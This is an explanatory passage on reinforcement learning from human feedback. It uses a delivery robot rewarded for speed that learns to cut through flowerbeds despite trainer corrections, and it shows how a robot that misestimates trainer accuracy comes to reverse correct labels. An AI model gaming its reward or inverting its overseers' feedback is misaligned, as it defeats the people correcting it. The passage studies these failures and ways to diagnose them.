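A delivery robot that earns points for speed and loses none for driving through flowerbeds learns to prefer a shortcut through them, though its trainers keep marking the shortcut as wrong. Suppose the trainers have a C of 0.9, measured against what the owner wants, and the robot's own ratings match what the owner wants on 70% of the labelled moves. If the trainers' mistakes are independent of the robot's, the two agree 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. The robot therefore underestimates C but still treats the trainers' labels as right more often than wrong.

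Some trainers comment mainly when something goes wrong. If such a trainer's labels are 90% accurate but the robot's estimate is right on only 30% of the labeled moves, the two agree on only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of them. The robot then starts reversing the trainer's labels, and more labels of this kind would make it more confident that they are wrong.

Yamagata and colleagues sensibly advise checking both the trainer and the set-up when C is low. But their tests couldn't show whether this advice works, because the simulated trainers and the agent learned from the same rewards.

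The agent's state may leave out something the trainer can see. If a robot can't detect whether the floor is wet, a trainer who approves of a route only when the floor is dry will seem to contradict themselves. Their estimated C could be close to 0.5 even though every label was right. This is another case of hidden context, and the solution is to add a sensor or a feature to the state.

A manager can look for the cause by comparing the trainers. If one trainer has a low estimated C and also disagrees with the rest, that trainer is the more likely problem. If all of them have low estimates in the same states but agree among themselves, the reward function is the first thing to check. Any two of five independent trainers whose true C is 0.9 would agree 82% of the time, even while the robot estimated C at 0.34 for all five. Agreement isn't proof, because the trainers could share a misunderstanding,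 so someone still has to look at the moves and decide who is right.

Until then, the agent could give suspicious labels a weight of zero instead of a negative weight. It would lose the information in truly adversarial labels, which was quite useful in the Bristol simulations. But mistakenly ignoring a good trainer does much less harm than doing the opposite of what the trainer says.
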